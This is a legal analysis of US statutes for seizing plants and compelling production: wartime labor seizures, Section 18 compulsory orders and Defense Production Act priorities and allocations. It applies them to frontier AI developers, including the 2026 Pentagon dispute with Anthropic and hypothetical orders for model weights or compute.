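Most wartime seizures aimed to restart ordinary production, with the same managers and workers making the same goods. The government found it harder to change how a company was run. At Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker the Army seized in 1941, the War Department pressed the board to replace uncooperative managers. Within three months of regaining the plant, the company had fallen behind in production again, and according to the Army's history, it improved only when the old managers returned. When the Navy took over badly run plants in cases unrelated to strikes, its appointees often stayed for a year or more.

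Suppose that the 1943 Act is in force in wartime and several hundred researchers at a frontier AI developer walk out because the company has agreed to a military contract. Their reason would probably not matter. Wartime seizures followed strikes over housing and racial discrimination as well as pay, so a protest against a contract could qualify as a "labor disturbance". The President would still have to show that the walkout had interrupted the company's operation. A fairly small staff can keep a trained model available to customers, so an interruption might at first be visible only in the training of the next model.

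The larger difference is that strikers mean to return to their jobs, whereas researchers who object to working for the military could leave for good. In 1943 the government could offer strikers a neutral employer and sometimes a raise, but an Army takeover would hardly bring those researchers back. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. If the government had already seized the company under the 1943 act, Section 6 would have allowed each of them to quit. Anyone who organized the letter or funded the walkout from outside might have committed a crime, but prosecuting them would not have brought the employees back to work.

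The remedy in *United Mine Workers* would be weak here as well. It worked against a union with a large treasury and a leader its members followed. Most AI researchers have no union, so there would be no treasury to fine and perhaps no one who could call the others back to work. Courts could stop departing staff from taking confidential files, but could not make them explain the systems to whoever took over.

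The wage freeze could even make it harder to keep researchers. They receive much of their pay in shares, which might lose value after a seizure, and the agency in charge could not raise their pay on its own authority. It would have to apply to the War Labor Board, which no longer exists, and wait for the President's approval while other companies made the researchers offers. A new statute that relied on keeping the staff would have to let the agency raise their pay from the first day.

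## Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948

Congress revived the draft less than a year after the War Labor Disputes Act ended. Section 18 of the new draft law, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, lets the President place compulsory orders with companies and seize the plants of those that do not fill them. He can use this power without a war, proclaimed emergency or strike, so a President who wanted to seize an American plant in peacetime would probably turn to this section first. But its limits are considerable. It covers only goods for the armed forces and the nuclear program, and since 1973 the President has had to give Congress sixty days' notice of any large order.

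### How the government places an order

The process starts when the President finds that prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials" is in the interest of national security. The text requires him to consult the National Security Resources Board first, but a reorganization plan abolished the Board in June 1953, along with its chairman's duty to give this advice, so the President no longer has to consult anyone.

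Congress must have authorized the purchase of the goods "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program in 1948. Congress later abolished the Commission and gave its functions to other agencies, so the Department of Energy could presumably use the section for warheads. The President can order radar sets for the Air Force if Congress has authorized their purchase, but he can't order them for civilian airports, even if he thinks the airports are vital.

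The head of any agency can place the order on the President's behalf. The order can go only to a company with a plant, mine or other facility that already makes or supplies the goods, or that the President determines the company could readily convert to do so. The agency must tell the company that the order comes under Section 18, so officials cannot later treat an ordinary contract as a compulsory one. Officials must also give small businesses a fair share of the orders. A small business here is an independent firm with no more than 500 employees and no dominant position in its industry, and some young AI developers would qualify.

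The company must then give the order whatever precedence over its other orders the President prescribes, and fill it within the time he sets "or as soon thereafter as possible".

### The four defaults and what follows

The President may take possession if the company "refuses or fails" to do any of the following:

- give the order the required precedence
- fill it by the deadline, or as soon afterwards as the President determines to be possible
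- produce the kind or quality of goods ordered
- furnish the goods at the negotiated price or, if the two sides cannot agree on one, at a price settled later

Section 18 is less strict about price than the 1916 law, which lets the government set it. A company that receives a Section 18 order can dispute the price, but it has to deliver in the meantime. If the Army offers $70 million for a batch of steel and the mill wants $90 million, the mill has to ship the steel and can argue about the other $20 million afterwards.

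The word "fails" is harsher than "refuses" because it also covers a company that fails to deliver without refusing to, such as one whose workers have walked out or whose furnace has broken down. Section 18 can therefore apply to a plant on strike, whereas the 1940 law could not until Congress amended it in 1943.

If a company defaults on an order, the President may take "immediate possession" of any of its facilities, including ones unrelated to the order. A government agency then runs the facility to produce the articles the government requires. The United States owes "fair and just compensation" for goods and the rental of a plant. The section has no formula for the rent and no rule on when the government must return the plant.

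State and federal laws on employees' health, safety, security and employment standards continue to apply in a seized plant. Unlike the 1943 Act, Section 18 doesn't freeze wages or make it a crime to organize a strike there. An agency that took over a struck plant would have to bargain with the strikers or ask a court for an injunction like the one the government won against the coal miners.

The criminal penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. It applies only to a company or officer who "willfully" fails or refuses to carry out the two duties. A company that tries its best but misses the deadline can therefore lose possession of its plant even though nobody there has committed a crime.

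### The steel clause

Subsection (h) applies only to steel, which was scarce in the late 1940s. Chief Justice Fred Vinson noted in his dissent in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that even before the Korean War, mills producing above their theoretical capacity could not meet civilian demand. The subsection lets the President, acting through the Secretary of Defense, require every steel producer to reserve the same percentage of its output for firms with military orders. At 8 percent, a company that makes 10 million tons a year would reserve 800,000 tons, and one that makes 1 million tons would reserve 80,000.

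The steel clause is in several ways tougher on producers than an ordinary Section 18 order. The notice rule for large orders doesn't cover it. A producer that refuses commits a felony, on its face without any need to prove willfulness, and the punishment combines prison with a fine. The clause also doesn't provide for payment, and the section's compensation rule covers only the other orders and seizures. If the Army took a mill under the clause, the owner would have to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of just compensation.

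But the clause applies only when a producer "refuses", so a strike would not trigger it. It would also be of little use in a strike, because a closed mill has no output from which to take 8 percent.

Congress originally required the President to report every six months if the share exceeded 10 percent of national production. It removed that duty in 1990, and the clause now has no reporting requirement.

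The steel clause is a useful precedent because Congress put the same duty on every company in a named industry, so that no producer was put at a disadvantage to its rivals. A modern version might require each large cloud provider to reserve an equal share of its compute for government safety testing. The comparison is imperfect because the value of an hour of compute depends on the chip, although steel also varies by grade.

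### Orders above $25 million

Under a November 1973 amendment, the government must notify the Senate and House Armed Services Committees in writing before placing any order that requires payments of more than $25 million. It must then wait 60 days of continuous session of Congress, and it can place the order only if neither house passes a resolution of disapproval in that time. Congress has never adjusted the threshold for inflation, so the rule now covers many orders that would once have been too small. In today's prices, the 1973 threshold would be well over $150 million.

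Weekends and short breaks count towards the 60 days, but days when either house is adjourned for more than three days do not. A final adjournment at the end of a session breaks the continuity, so the count would presumably start again. If the Pentagon gave notice in mid-November 2026 and Congress ended its session at the start of January, the wait could last until early March.

The Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The notice and the waiting period probably still bind the President, because neither depends on one chamber acting alone. His lawyers might argue that the whole 1973 rule is void without the veto, but a court would more likely strike down only the veto. Congress could still use the 60 days to pass an ordinary bill against the order, though the President could veto it.

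### Why Truman did not use it in 1952

Section 18 was almost four years old when the steelworkers called their strike for April 9, 1952. The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) lists Section 18 among three options that Truman considered. The Truman Library's *steel strike 1952* suggests that it did not seem to fit because the industry was not defaulting on its orders. Justice Harold Burton noted in the steel case that the government had placed no Section 18 orders with the mills, so they had nothing to default on.

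Justice Tom Clark did not think this excused the government. As Truman's Attorney General, he had called the President's inherent emergency power "exceedingly great" in a 1949 letter to a Senate committee. In 1952 he still believed that the President had extensive authority in a grave emergency, but only where Congress had not set a procedure for that kind of crisis. He relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of ships bound for French ports, but the navy, on the President's instructions, had seized one coming from a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the instructions could not make the seizure lawful.

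Clark counted three procedures Congress had provided for the steel dispute. Truman had tried mediation under the Defense Production Act, but not the Taft-Hartley injunction or Section 18. Clark noted that the words "refuses or fails" made Section 18 significantly broader than the laws of 1916 and 1940. In a footnote, he complained that the government had never explained, in its briefs or at oral argument, why it could not have complied with the section in time. The government could apparently have ordered the types of steel that defense production needed and had the mills ship them directly to the makers of planes, tanks and munitions. The orders did not have to cover a mill's whole output.

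Clark also had evidence that the process could be quick. According to an Army Ordnance report in the National Archives, the government served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company in Pennsylvania on September 13, 1918, and seized its plant the same day. It apparently did the same to the Mosler Safe Company in Ohio. According to the same report, the government also seized the Smith and Wesson plant on September 13, after the company had failed to deliver under a compulsory order issued the week before. The government therefore formally had the default it needed, even if it was really punishing the company for defying a labor board.

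These cases suggest that officials could easily create a default by setting a deadline no company could meet. Section 18 offers some protection, since a late company is in default only if it also fails to deliver as soon as possible afterwards, but the President decides how soon was possible.

A weakness in Clark's argument is that Section 18 would have given Truman less than he wanted. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (June 10, 1952), Truman said the country also needed steel for power equipment, freight cars and oil production. Most of that steel was for private buyers. The government might have seized whole mills after a default on military orders, but it could have run them only to produce what the government required. Section 18 might still have secured the steel for ammunition, the most urgent need.

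Vinson drew the opposite conclusion from the section in his dissent. He reasoned that if Congress allowed a seizure over an unfilled order that might not be crucial to defense, it could hardly have meant to forbid one in a real emergency. Clark's reading seems better, because the conditions Congress attached to the power would barely limit a President who could ignore them whenever he judged the need great enough.

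The workers struck on June 2, the day of the Court's decision. Eight days later, Truman told Congress that of the two main courses, only a Taft-Hartley injunction was open to him. He thought an injunction would be unfair to the union, so he asked for a new seizure law. He did not mention Section 18, although Clark had just drawn attention to it. The Senate voted down his proposal 47 to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use Taft-Hartley. By then the companies and the union had promised to cooperate on essential military production. If they kept that promise, the government would have had trouble finding a default under a law confined to military goods.

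It is less clear whether the government prepared to use Section 18 later that summer. The Delaware Gazette reports that Truman ended the strike by threatening to use his powers under the Selective Service Act, which forced the two sides to negotiate. This is plausible, but a local newspaper's account from decades later is thin evidence, and it doesn't establish that officials had drafted any orders. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Settlement of the Steel Strike* (1952) announced on July 24 that six major companies had agreed with the union on the basic issues, but it doesn't mention the Act.

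### Executive Order 12742 and the lapse of 1990

The Defense Production Act, the usual basis for priority orders, expired in October 1990, while American forces were gathering in the Persian Gulf. Congress did not renew it until August 1991. President George H. W. Bush filled part of the gap with *Executive Order 12742*, signed on January 8, 1991.

The order's terms make most sense as a response to the lapse, though the order does not mention it. It kept existing orders and regulations under the Defense Production Act in force "to the extent supported by any law". It also treated the Act's rules on priority orders as rules for carrying out Section 18 and the two older wartime laws. A manufacturer that already had a priority order for aircraft parts therefore could not assume that that priority order had lost its force.

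As with the wartime laws, Bush delegated the power to place orders under Section 18 but not the power to seize plants. When the Secretary of Defense asked for a particular article, the responsible official had ten days to act or refer the disagreement to the President's national security adviser.

Section 18 was only a partial substitute for the missing Act. Like the two wartime laws, it does not mention services. A Section 18 order above $25 million also required 60 days' notice, and the war that began the following week lasted about six weeks. The wartime laws impose no such wait, which may be one reason Bush relied on all three.

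Executive Order 12742 would become important again if Title I of the Defense Production Act lapsed on December 11, 2026. Officials could still place compulsory orders for military goods under Section 18, but they would have no similar fallback for services or civilian emergencies.

### A $200 million order for a model

Suppose that in early 2027 the Pentagon wants to run a frontier model on a classified network with no connection to the internet. It offers the developer $200 million for a copy of the weights, and the developer declines.

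The Pentagon first needs a purchase that Congress has authorized for the armed forces alone. Money for military AI software in the annual defense bills might be enough. This limit concerns the purchase, not the type of product, so the Army can buy trucks exclusively for its own use even if farmers drive the same kind of truck. The developer's objection that its model is a general-purpose product with millions of civilian users would therefore probably be weak. The developer would have a better case if civilian agencies also used the network.

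The Secretary of Defense can then make the national-security finding under Bush's order. At $200 million, the notice rule applies. The timetable might look like this if no long adjournment interrupts the count:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 22 | The Secretary of Defense makes the finding |
| March 1 | The government notifies both Armed Services Committees |
| April 30 | The 60th day passes |
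| May 3 | The government places the order, with 30 days to deliver |
| June 2 | The deadline passes without delivery |
| June 3 | The President may take possession, if he determines that the developer could have delivered |

The first possible seizure comes about three months after the notice. A formal two-week adjournment at Easter would push the last four dates back by two weeks. In recent years, however, Congress has often held brief sessions every few days during its breaks, which would keep the count running. Officials might try to avoid the wait by placing eight orders of exactly $25 million each, since the rule covers only orders above that amount. A court could well see that as evasion if all eight were for the same set of weights.

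The developer's best defense is probably that weights are not an "article". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff law meant material things and did not cover digital files sent electronically. That case concerned a different statute, but Congress wrote Section 18 in 1948, when an article for the armed forces almost certainly meant a physical object. The government would reply that the military has bought software for decades and that the section covers companies "furnishing" goods as well as producing them. It could also order the weights delivered on encrypted drives, which would make the delivery physical and might suit an isolated network anyway. A court could go either way, though using drives would help the government.

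Hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers, is much harder to fit under Section 18, which covers only "articles or materials". As under section 4882, hosted access looks like a service. For the same reason, the government probably could not order the developer's engineers to install the model, keep it running or fix it later. Without that help, the weights may be worth far less than $200 million.

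Under the third default, the President may seize a plant if the company fails to produce the "kind or quality" of article ordered. The Pentagon might therefore order a version of the model that doesn't refuse certain military requests. If the developer already had one, it would have to hand it over. If it had to train a new version, the government would need to show that the developer's facilities could readily be converted to the work. The developer would answer that changing a model's behavior is research, with no guaranteed result.

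If the developer still did not deliver, the President would have to order the seizure himself. The government could then occupy the developer's facilities and operate them to make the copy. Rented compute would again be an obstacle, since the section covers only facilities "of such person", meaning the company that received the order.

A developer that delivered on time would keep its facilities and commit no crime, but it would still face risks. The order might take precedence over its commitments to other customers, and Section 18 doesn't protect it from their lawsuits. The price could remain in dispute long after the developer delivered the weights. The section would also give the developer no control over how the military stored or used the copy, whereas a shell manufacturer loses nothing more once it delivers its shells. The section doesn't limit the number of orders, so the government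 could also order the next model, with another 60 days' notice if the price exceeded $25 million.

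## Priorities and allocations under the Defense Production Act

Unlike section 18, Title I of the Defense Production Act is not limited to goods and does not make the government wait sixty days before placing a large order. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, and the Pentagon now uses Title I for ordinary purchases. But under Title I the President can only direct what companies produce and whom they serve. He cannot take over a company, dismiss its managers or occupy its buildings, even if the company refuses an order.

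### What the text authorizes

The main provision is 50 U.S.C. 4511. Its priority power lets the President require a company to perform the contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. A company could otherwise avoid this by declining the work, so he may also require "acceptance and performance" of such contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. The allocation power lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. He can use both powers without finding that there is a war or an emergency.

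The priority power doesn't cover employment contracts. The government can order a company to provide engineering support, but it can't use a priority order to make a particular engineer take the job.

The Act defines its terms broadly. "National defense" covers military and energy production, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can include computer systems. "Materials" include products, components and the technical information needed to use them. "Services" include any effort needed to develop or use a "critical technology item", and the President decides which technologies are critical. A developer could still argue that model weights are not a "material", as it might argue under Section 18 that they are not an "article". Winning that argument would help it less than under Section 18, because the government could still order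 it to run the model, which would count as a service.

Under subsection (b), the President can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting that market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Taking some of one chipmaker's output for the Army would probably not require these findings, but deciding which American companies may buy advanced chips at all would. The subsection mentions only materials, so the government could argue that it can control cloud computing, which is a service, without making the findings.

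A company or person that willfully disobeys a priority or allocation order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a frontier AI developer, though the threat of prison might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court could face much larger fines for contempt.

A company that complies gets a protection that Section 18 lacks. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody is liable for damages for an act that results from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud provider that put an Air Force order ahead of a bank's work could therefore cite this provision as a defense if the bank sued. But in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), which arose from the manufacture of Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that the provision does not require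 the government to reimburse companies for their losses. The bank would probably get nothing from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a steel contract because the government had taken the mill's whole output, and the Court held that the government owed the buyer no compensation.

The same section bars a company from charging more for a rated order, or setting different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. This rule would matter in the dispute with Anthropic.

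### How a rated order works

In 2012 President Barack Obama divided the Title I powers among six departments. Commerce received authority over everything except food, energy, health resources, civil transportation and water, so its authority includes chips, cloud computing and AI models. Commerce lets the Pentagon and other agencies place rated orders under its regulations, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. part 700).

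Suppose an Air Force contractor needs 500 servers for a radar program by March 1. Its order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. The rating might be DO-A7, where DO is the ordinary grade and A7 stands for electronic and communications equipment. DX orders, which the Pentagon reserves for its most important programs, take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders.

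The server maker normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. It can't use an earlier promise of the servers to a bank as a reason to refuse. If earlier rated orders fill its production line, it must reject the March 1 date but offer the earliest date it can meet. Once it accepts, it needs to rearrange its schedule only as much as the delivery date requires, so the bank may still get its servers on time.

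The server maker must also put the rating on its own orders for parts. The chip supplier must then give those orders priority, and so on down the supply chain. This could help the government when an AI developer rents its compute. If the Army placed a rated order for access to a model, the developer could pass the rating on to its cloud provider.

Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order if:

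- the buyer will not or cannot meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment
- the company doesn't supply the item or perform the service
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years
- the buyer is a private firm that makes the item or performs the service itself
- filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act

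A company's grounds for refusal apply "unless Commerce directs otherwise," which is a large exception because it lets the department that runs the system remove them. A company can ask Commerce for an exemption, but it must normally keep complying while it waits for an answer.

### From metal quotas to ventilators

The government used the allocation power most fully during the Korean War. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect in July 1951, officials estimated the quarterly supply of steel, copper and aluminum and divided it among government agencies, which passed shares on to manufacturers. A refrigerator maker that had used up its allotment could not legally buy more steel for refrigerators, even if a mill was willing to sell it.

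Priority orders have since become routine, and the Defense Department has said it places about 300,000 a year. Most are ordinary purchases from companies that wanted the business anyway, so the number shows that the system works but gives little indication of how courts would treat an order that a company resisted.

The pandemic orders of 2020 were more visible. In April the Department of Health and Human Services announced a $489.4 million rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. That same month, after President Trump had invoked the Act against it, 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirator masks over three months. Officials also put priority ratings on equipment and chemicals for vaccine development.

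The General Motors contract is weak precedent for forcing a company to make something new. General Motors didn't ordinarily make ventilators, but it had already begun working with a ventilator company, Ventec, before Trump issued his order, and it never asked a court whether it could refuse.

The government used the allocation power as recently as April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued a rule to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country without its approval. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memorandum on what the government could do without new legislation, slightly overstates the power's disuse by dating its last use to the Cold War. But the 2020 rule was a temporary export restriction, and nothing since the 1950s has resembled the metal quotas.

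### Reports, voluntary agreements and subsidies

Title VII of the Act contains milder powers. Under section 705, the President can obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defense. The department last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

President Joe Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. He told Commerce to require companies developing powerful AI models to report regularly on their training runs, their safety tests, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. Commerce was collecting some information by late January 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or to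 acquire a very large computing cluster. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule.

Critics had argued that the Act was meant to increase production, not restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument weak, and section 705 does cover more than production orders. But the Institute also found Biden's use of the section unusual, because older surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, while the reports he required would have continued indefinitely. Requiring developers to report is also much less restrictive than requiring them to stop.

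Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense with the President's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Trump used it for munitions in June 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes an arrangement that lets manufacturers work together in ways that might otherwise be anti-competitive. AI developers could use the same section to share findings about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree on a pause in training, though a company that did not want to pause could stay out.

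The energy spending of 2026 relies on Title III, through which the government pays for new production capacity. A petroleum determination summarized in Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) allows purchases, commitments and financial support for production, refining and transport. It does not use Title I's separate energy clause. A headline saying that a President has "invoked the Defense Production Act" may therefore mean that a company will receive money rather than an order.

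### Three demands on Anthropic

The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 arose from a contract that barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept this term. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened both to invoke the Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

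*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) assumes that Hegseth's threat concerned Title I. It draws on the work of James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, and Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI. Hegseth's legal position would have depended on what he ordered, so three possible demands need separate treatment.

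The government might only want Claude to answer its requests before those of other customers. This is an ordinary priority order for a service Anthropic already sells. The company's best argument would be that the Pentagon must still accept its regular terms, including the limits on use, but in making that argument the company would concede that the Pentagon's requests come first. The Pentagon wasn't complaining about slow service, however, so this demand would not have settled the dispute.

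The government might want the same Claude model without the contractual limits on its use. Its simplest argument would be that the order is for an existing product, because Claude's weights and abilities are the same whatever the contract forbids. The regulations let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but Commerce could direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the President distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

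Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not offer Claude to any customer without them. It could add that 50 U.S.C. 4557 forbids a company to set different terms for rated orders than for other comparable orders. Congress apparently expected the government to buy on ordinary commercial terms and wanted to protect it from worse ones. The government would reply that the section protects buyers and does not limit what the President can require.

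Bullock did not consider either side's case "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. But allocating something normally means dividing a limited supply among users, and the Pentagon already had access to Claude and wanted permission to do more with it. Commerce's regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the economy. Officials could amend those regulations, but a court might still ask what was in short supply.

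The government might instead order Anthropic to train a version of Claude that would not refuse the disputed tasks. It would point out that the Act covers anyone "capable" of performing a contract, whether or not they have done that work before. It could also rely on the definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both taken the view that companies can be required to accept orders for products they don't ordinarily make.

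Baker himself thinks that Congress should have written such a power clearly if it wanted one. The structure of the sentence supports him, because it lets the President require acceptance of a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and priority makes little sense for something nobody can buy. Commerce's regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Courts are also wary of reading vast powers into unclear statutes, as the Supreme Court showed when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

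AI developers often keep an internal version of a model, with little or no training to refuse requests, for testing. The government might order that version to avoid the argument about new products. But a company may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Commerce would have to override that ground for rejection as well.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts carry out their orders. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant the power it sought. The Pentagon would have a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could also raise the First Amendment. If decisions about training are editorial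 choices, an order to remove safety training might compel the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled this question, and several Justices were cautious about protecting algorithms in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

Because of the criminal penalties, a company in Anthropic's position would probably obey under protest and ask a court for an immediate temporary order. That might work in a dispute over contract terms, but it would be less useful if the company had already handed over a retrained model.

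### What the government did instead

The Pentagon did not issue an order under the Act. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat because, as Rozenshtein observed before the deadline, an order under the Act would mean that Claude was essential to national defense, while the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national defense.

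Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, blocked both measures while the case continued. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a separate procurement law. Both rulings were preliminary and neither concerned Title I, so they do not settle whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits.

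The threat could have worked without any ruling. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Baker writes that having a possible power is sometimes enough to get a result "through consultation without invoking the law".

### The Nvidia discussions

In November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned after a personal scandal, and Trump wanted him back. The Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that month that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board, a purpose even further from the Act's text. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, eleven days after he resigned, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*.

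The Pentagon denied the story. Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law to restore* reports that an unnamed official said the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his senior subordinates had made such a proposal. The Post's sources are also anonymous, and its report leaves unclear whether anyone mentioned the idea to Nvidia. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act to bring Jensen*, which retells the Post's report, adds that the board did not see the discussions as a threat, according to a person familiar with its thinking.

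Title I does not let a President choose a company's chief executive. An administration official described to the Post an indirect method, in which the government would make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would have cut into its commercial sales and profits. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the Act at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law did not support tying the company up in government contracts, according to The Daily Beast (2026). He thought export restrictions would have given the administration more leverage.

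The regulations support Greenwalt, since they forbid a buyer to use rated orders to obtain more than it needs or sooner than it needs it. The Pentagon would have had to show that real programs required the chips. But it buys so much computing equipment that it could probably have found such programs, and a court would have had difficulty determining that officials cared more about Huang than about the programs. An AI developer would face the same problem if officials used many genuine orders to punish it.

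### Could an allocation stop a training run?

The Act defines "facilities" to include all types of buildings except farms, churches and private homes, along with services relating to the buildings' use. A data center fits this definition much more easily than the word "plant" in the older laws. An allocation can also go directly to the cloud provider, so it doesn't matter who owns the building. Under Section 18, by contrast, the government can seize only the facilities of the company that received the order.

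Suppose a cloud company has 200,000 AI chips and rents 150,000 of them to a developer for a training run. Commerce orders the company to set aside 120,000 for defense work. That leaves at most 80,000 for the developer, so the run slows down or stops even though the developer has not disobeyed any order. If the developer sues for breach of contract, the liability shield gives the cloud company a defense.

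Commerce's regulations provide for this kind of set-aside and for allocation directives, which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using certain materials or facilities. As written, these directives come closer to a power to halt a training run than anything in the compulsory-order laws. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or order companies that do not meet them to put other work ahead of training dangerous models. The institute considers either step unlikely and calls the approach unprecedentedly aggressive.

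A bare order to stop would be hard to defend as an allocation. In the Korean War, the government kept aluminum from civilian manufacturers so that aircraft builders could have it. Officials who only wanted a data center's chips to sit idle would not be distributing its capacity to anyone. They could reply that the Act allows allocation "to such extent" as the President thinks necessary, and that protecting critical infrastructure from a dangerous model counts as national defense. A court might accept this if a model was already attacking power companies, but it would be harder to persuade if the danger was a forecast of what the model might do once trained.

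The government would do better to reserve the chips for another use, such as testing the same developer's models for safety or defending networks against AI attacks. This would fit the word "allocate", though judges might doubt the stated purpose if the testers used only a tenth of the capacity. Commerce's policy also requires the department to spread allocations equitably among suppliers, so singling out one data center because of its customer would be awkward.

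Limiting who can use a finished model might be easier. An order that let only hospitals and power companies use a model with strong cyber capabilities would at least distribute access to it. If a court treated the model as a material, the government would probably have to find that it was scarce, which is difficult when anyone who has the file can copy it. The government would therefore want to describe access as a service.

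None of these orders would give the government the weights. A developer that lost its rented chips could keep its latest copy of them and resume training later, perhaps in a data center abroad. The Act also does not let officials delete the weights, or enter the developer's premises to hold them until the danger passes. Section 705 allows inspections of premises and property, but only to obtain information.

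### When the Act expires

Even these powers depend on a law that Congress keeps extending for short periods. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. The Act lapsed during the Gulf crisis and again from October to November 2025.

The stopgap law of September 2026 kept the Act in force only until December 11. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on November 30 that another stopgap appeared inevitable. The White House suggested that it run through March 31, while the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee preferred February. A funding bill extends the Act only if it includes a clause doing so, so Congress could keep the government open and still let Title I lapse. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) listed the funding deadline as unresolved on December 3,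 a month before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers.

The threat to use the Act against Anthropic may have made a long renewal harder to pass. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

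The liability shield and the provision on voluntary agreements are permanent, so even if Title I lapsed, AI developers could still agree on a joint pause with the President's approval. The power to demand information is less certain to survive a lapse. By its own terms, section 705 lasts for two years after the Act stops being in effect, but Congress did not exempt it from the expiry date. A developer that received a demand for its training records during a lapse would have a reasonable argument for refusing.

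## The Defense Production Act's lapsed requisition and condemnation powers

Title I lets the government direct a company's property but not own it. For less than three years, Title II of the same Act also let the President requisition equipment and supplies by executive order and, from July 1951, take land and factories by condemnation in court. The government could use these powers even if the owner had not refused an order or broken any rule.

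### Requisition

The *Defense Production Act of 1950*, as Congress first passed it, covered "equipment, supplies, or component parts". It also covered the materials and facilities necessary to make, service or operate them. The President could take the property itself or only its use for a time. He first had to determine that:

- national defense required the use of the property
- the need was immediate and left no time for delay or for finding another source of supply
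- the government had exhausted all other means of obtaining the use of the property on fair and reasonable terms

Suppose that in early 1951 the Air Force needed a large forging press to make landing gear, and a company had one in storage. If another company was selling a suitable press, the Air Force had to buy that one. If the owner of the stored press would lease it at a fair rent, the Air Force had to accept the lease. The President could take the press only if these efforts failed. But he judged for himself whether they had failed, and the Act let him delegate the decision to an official.

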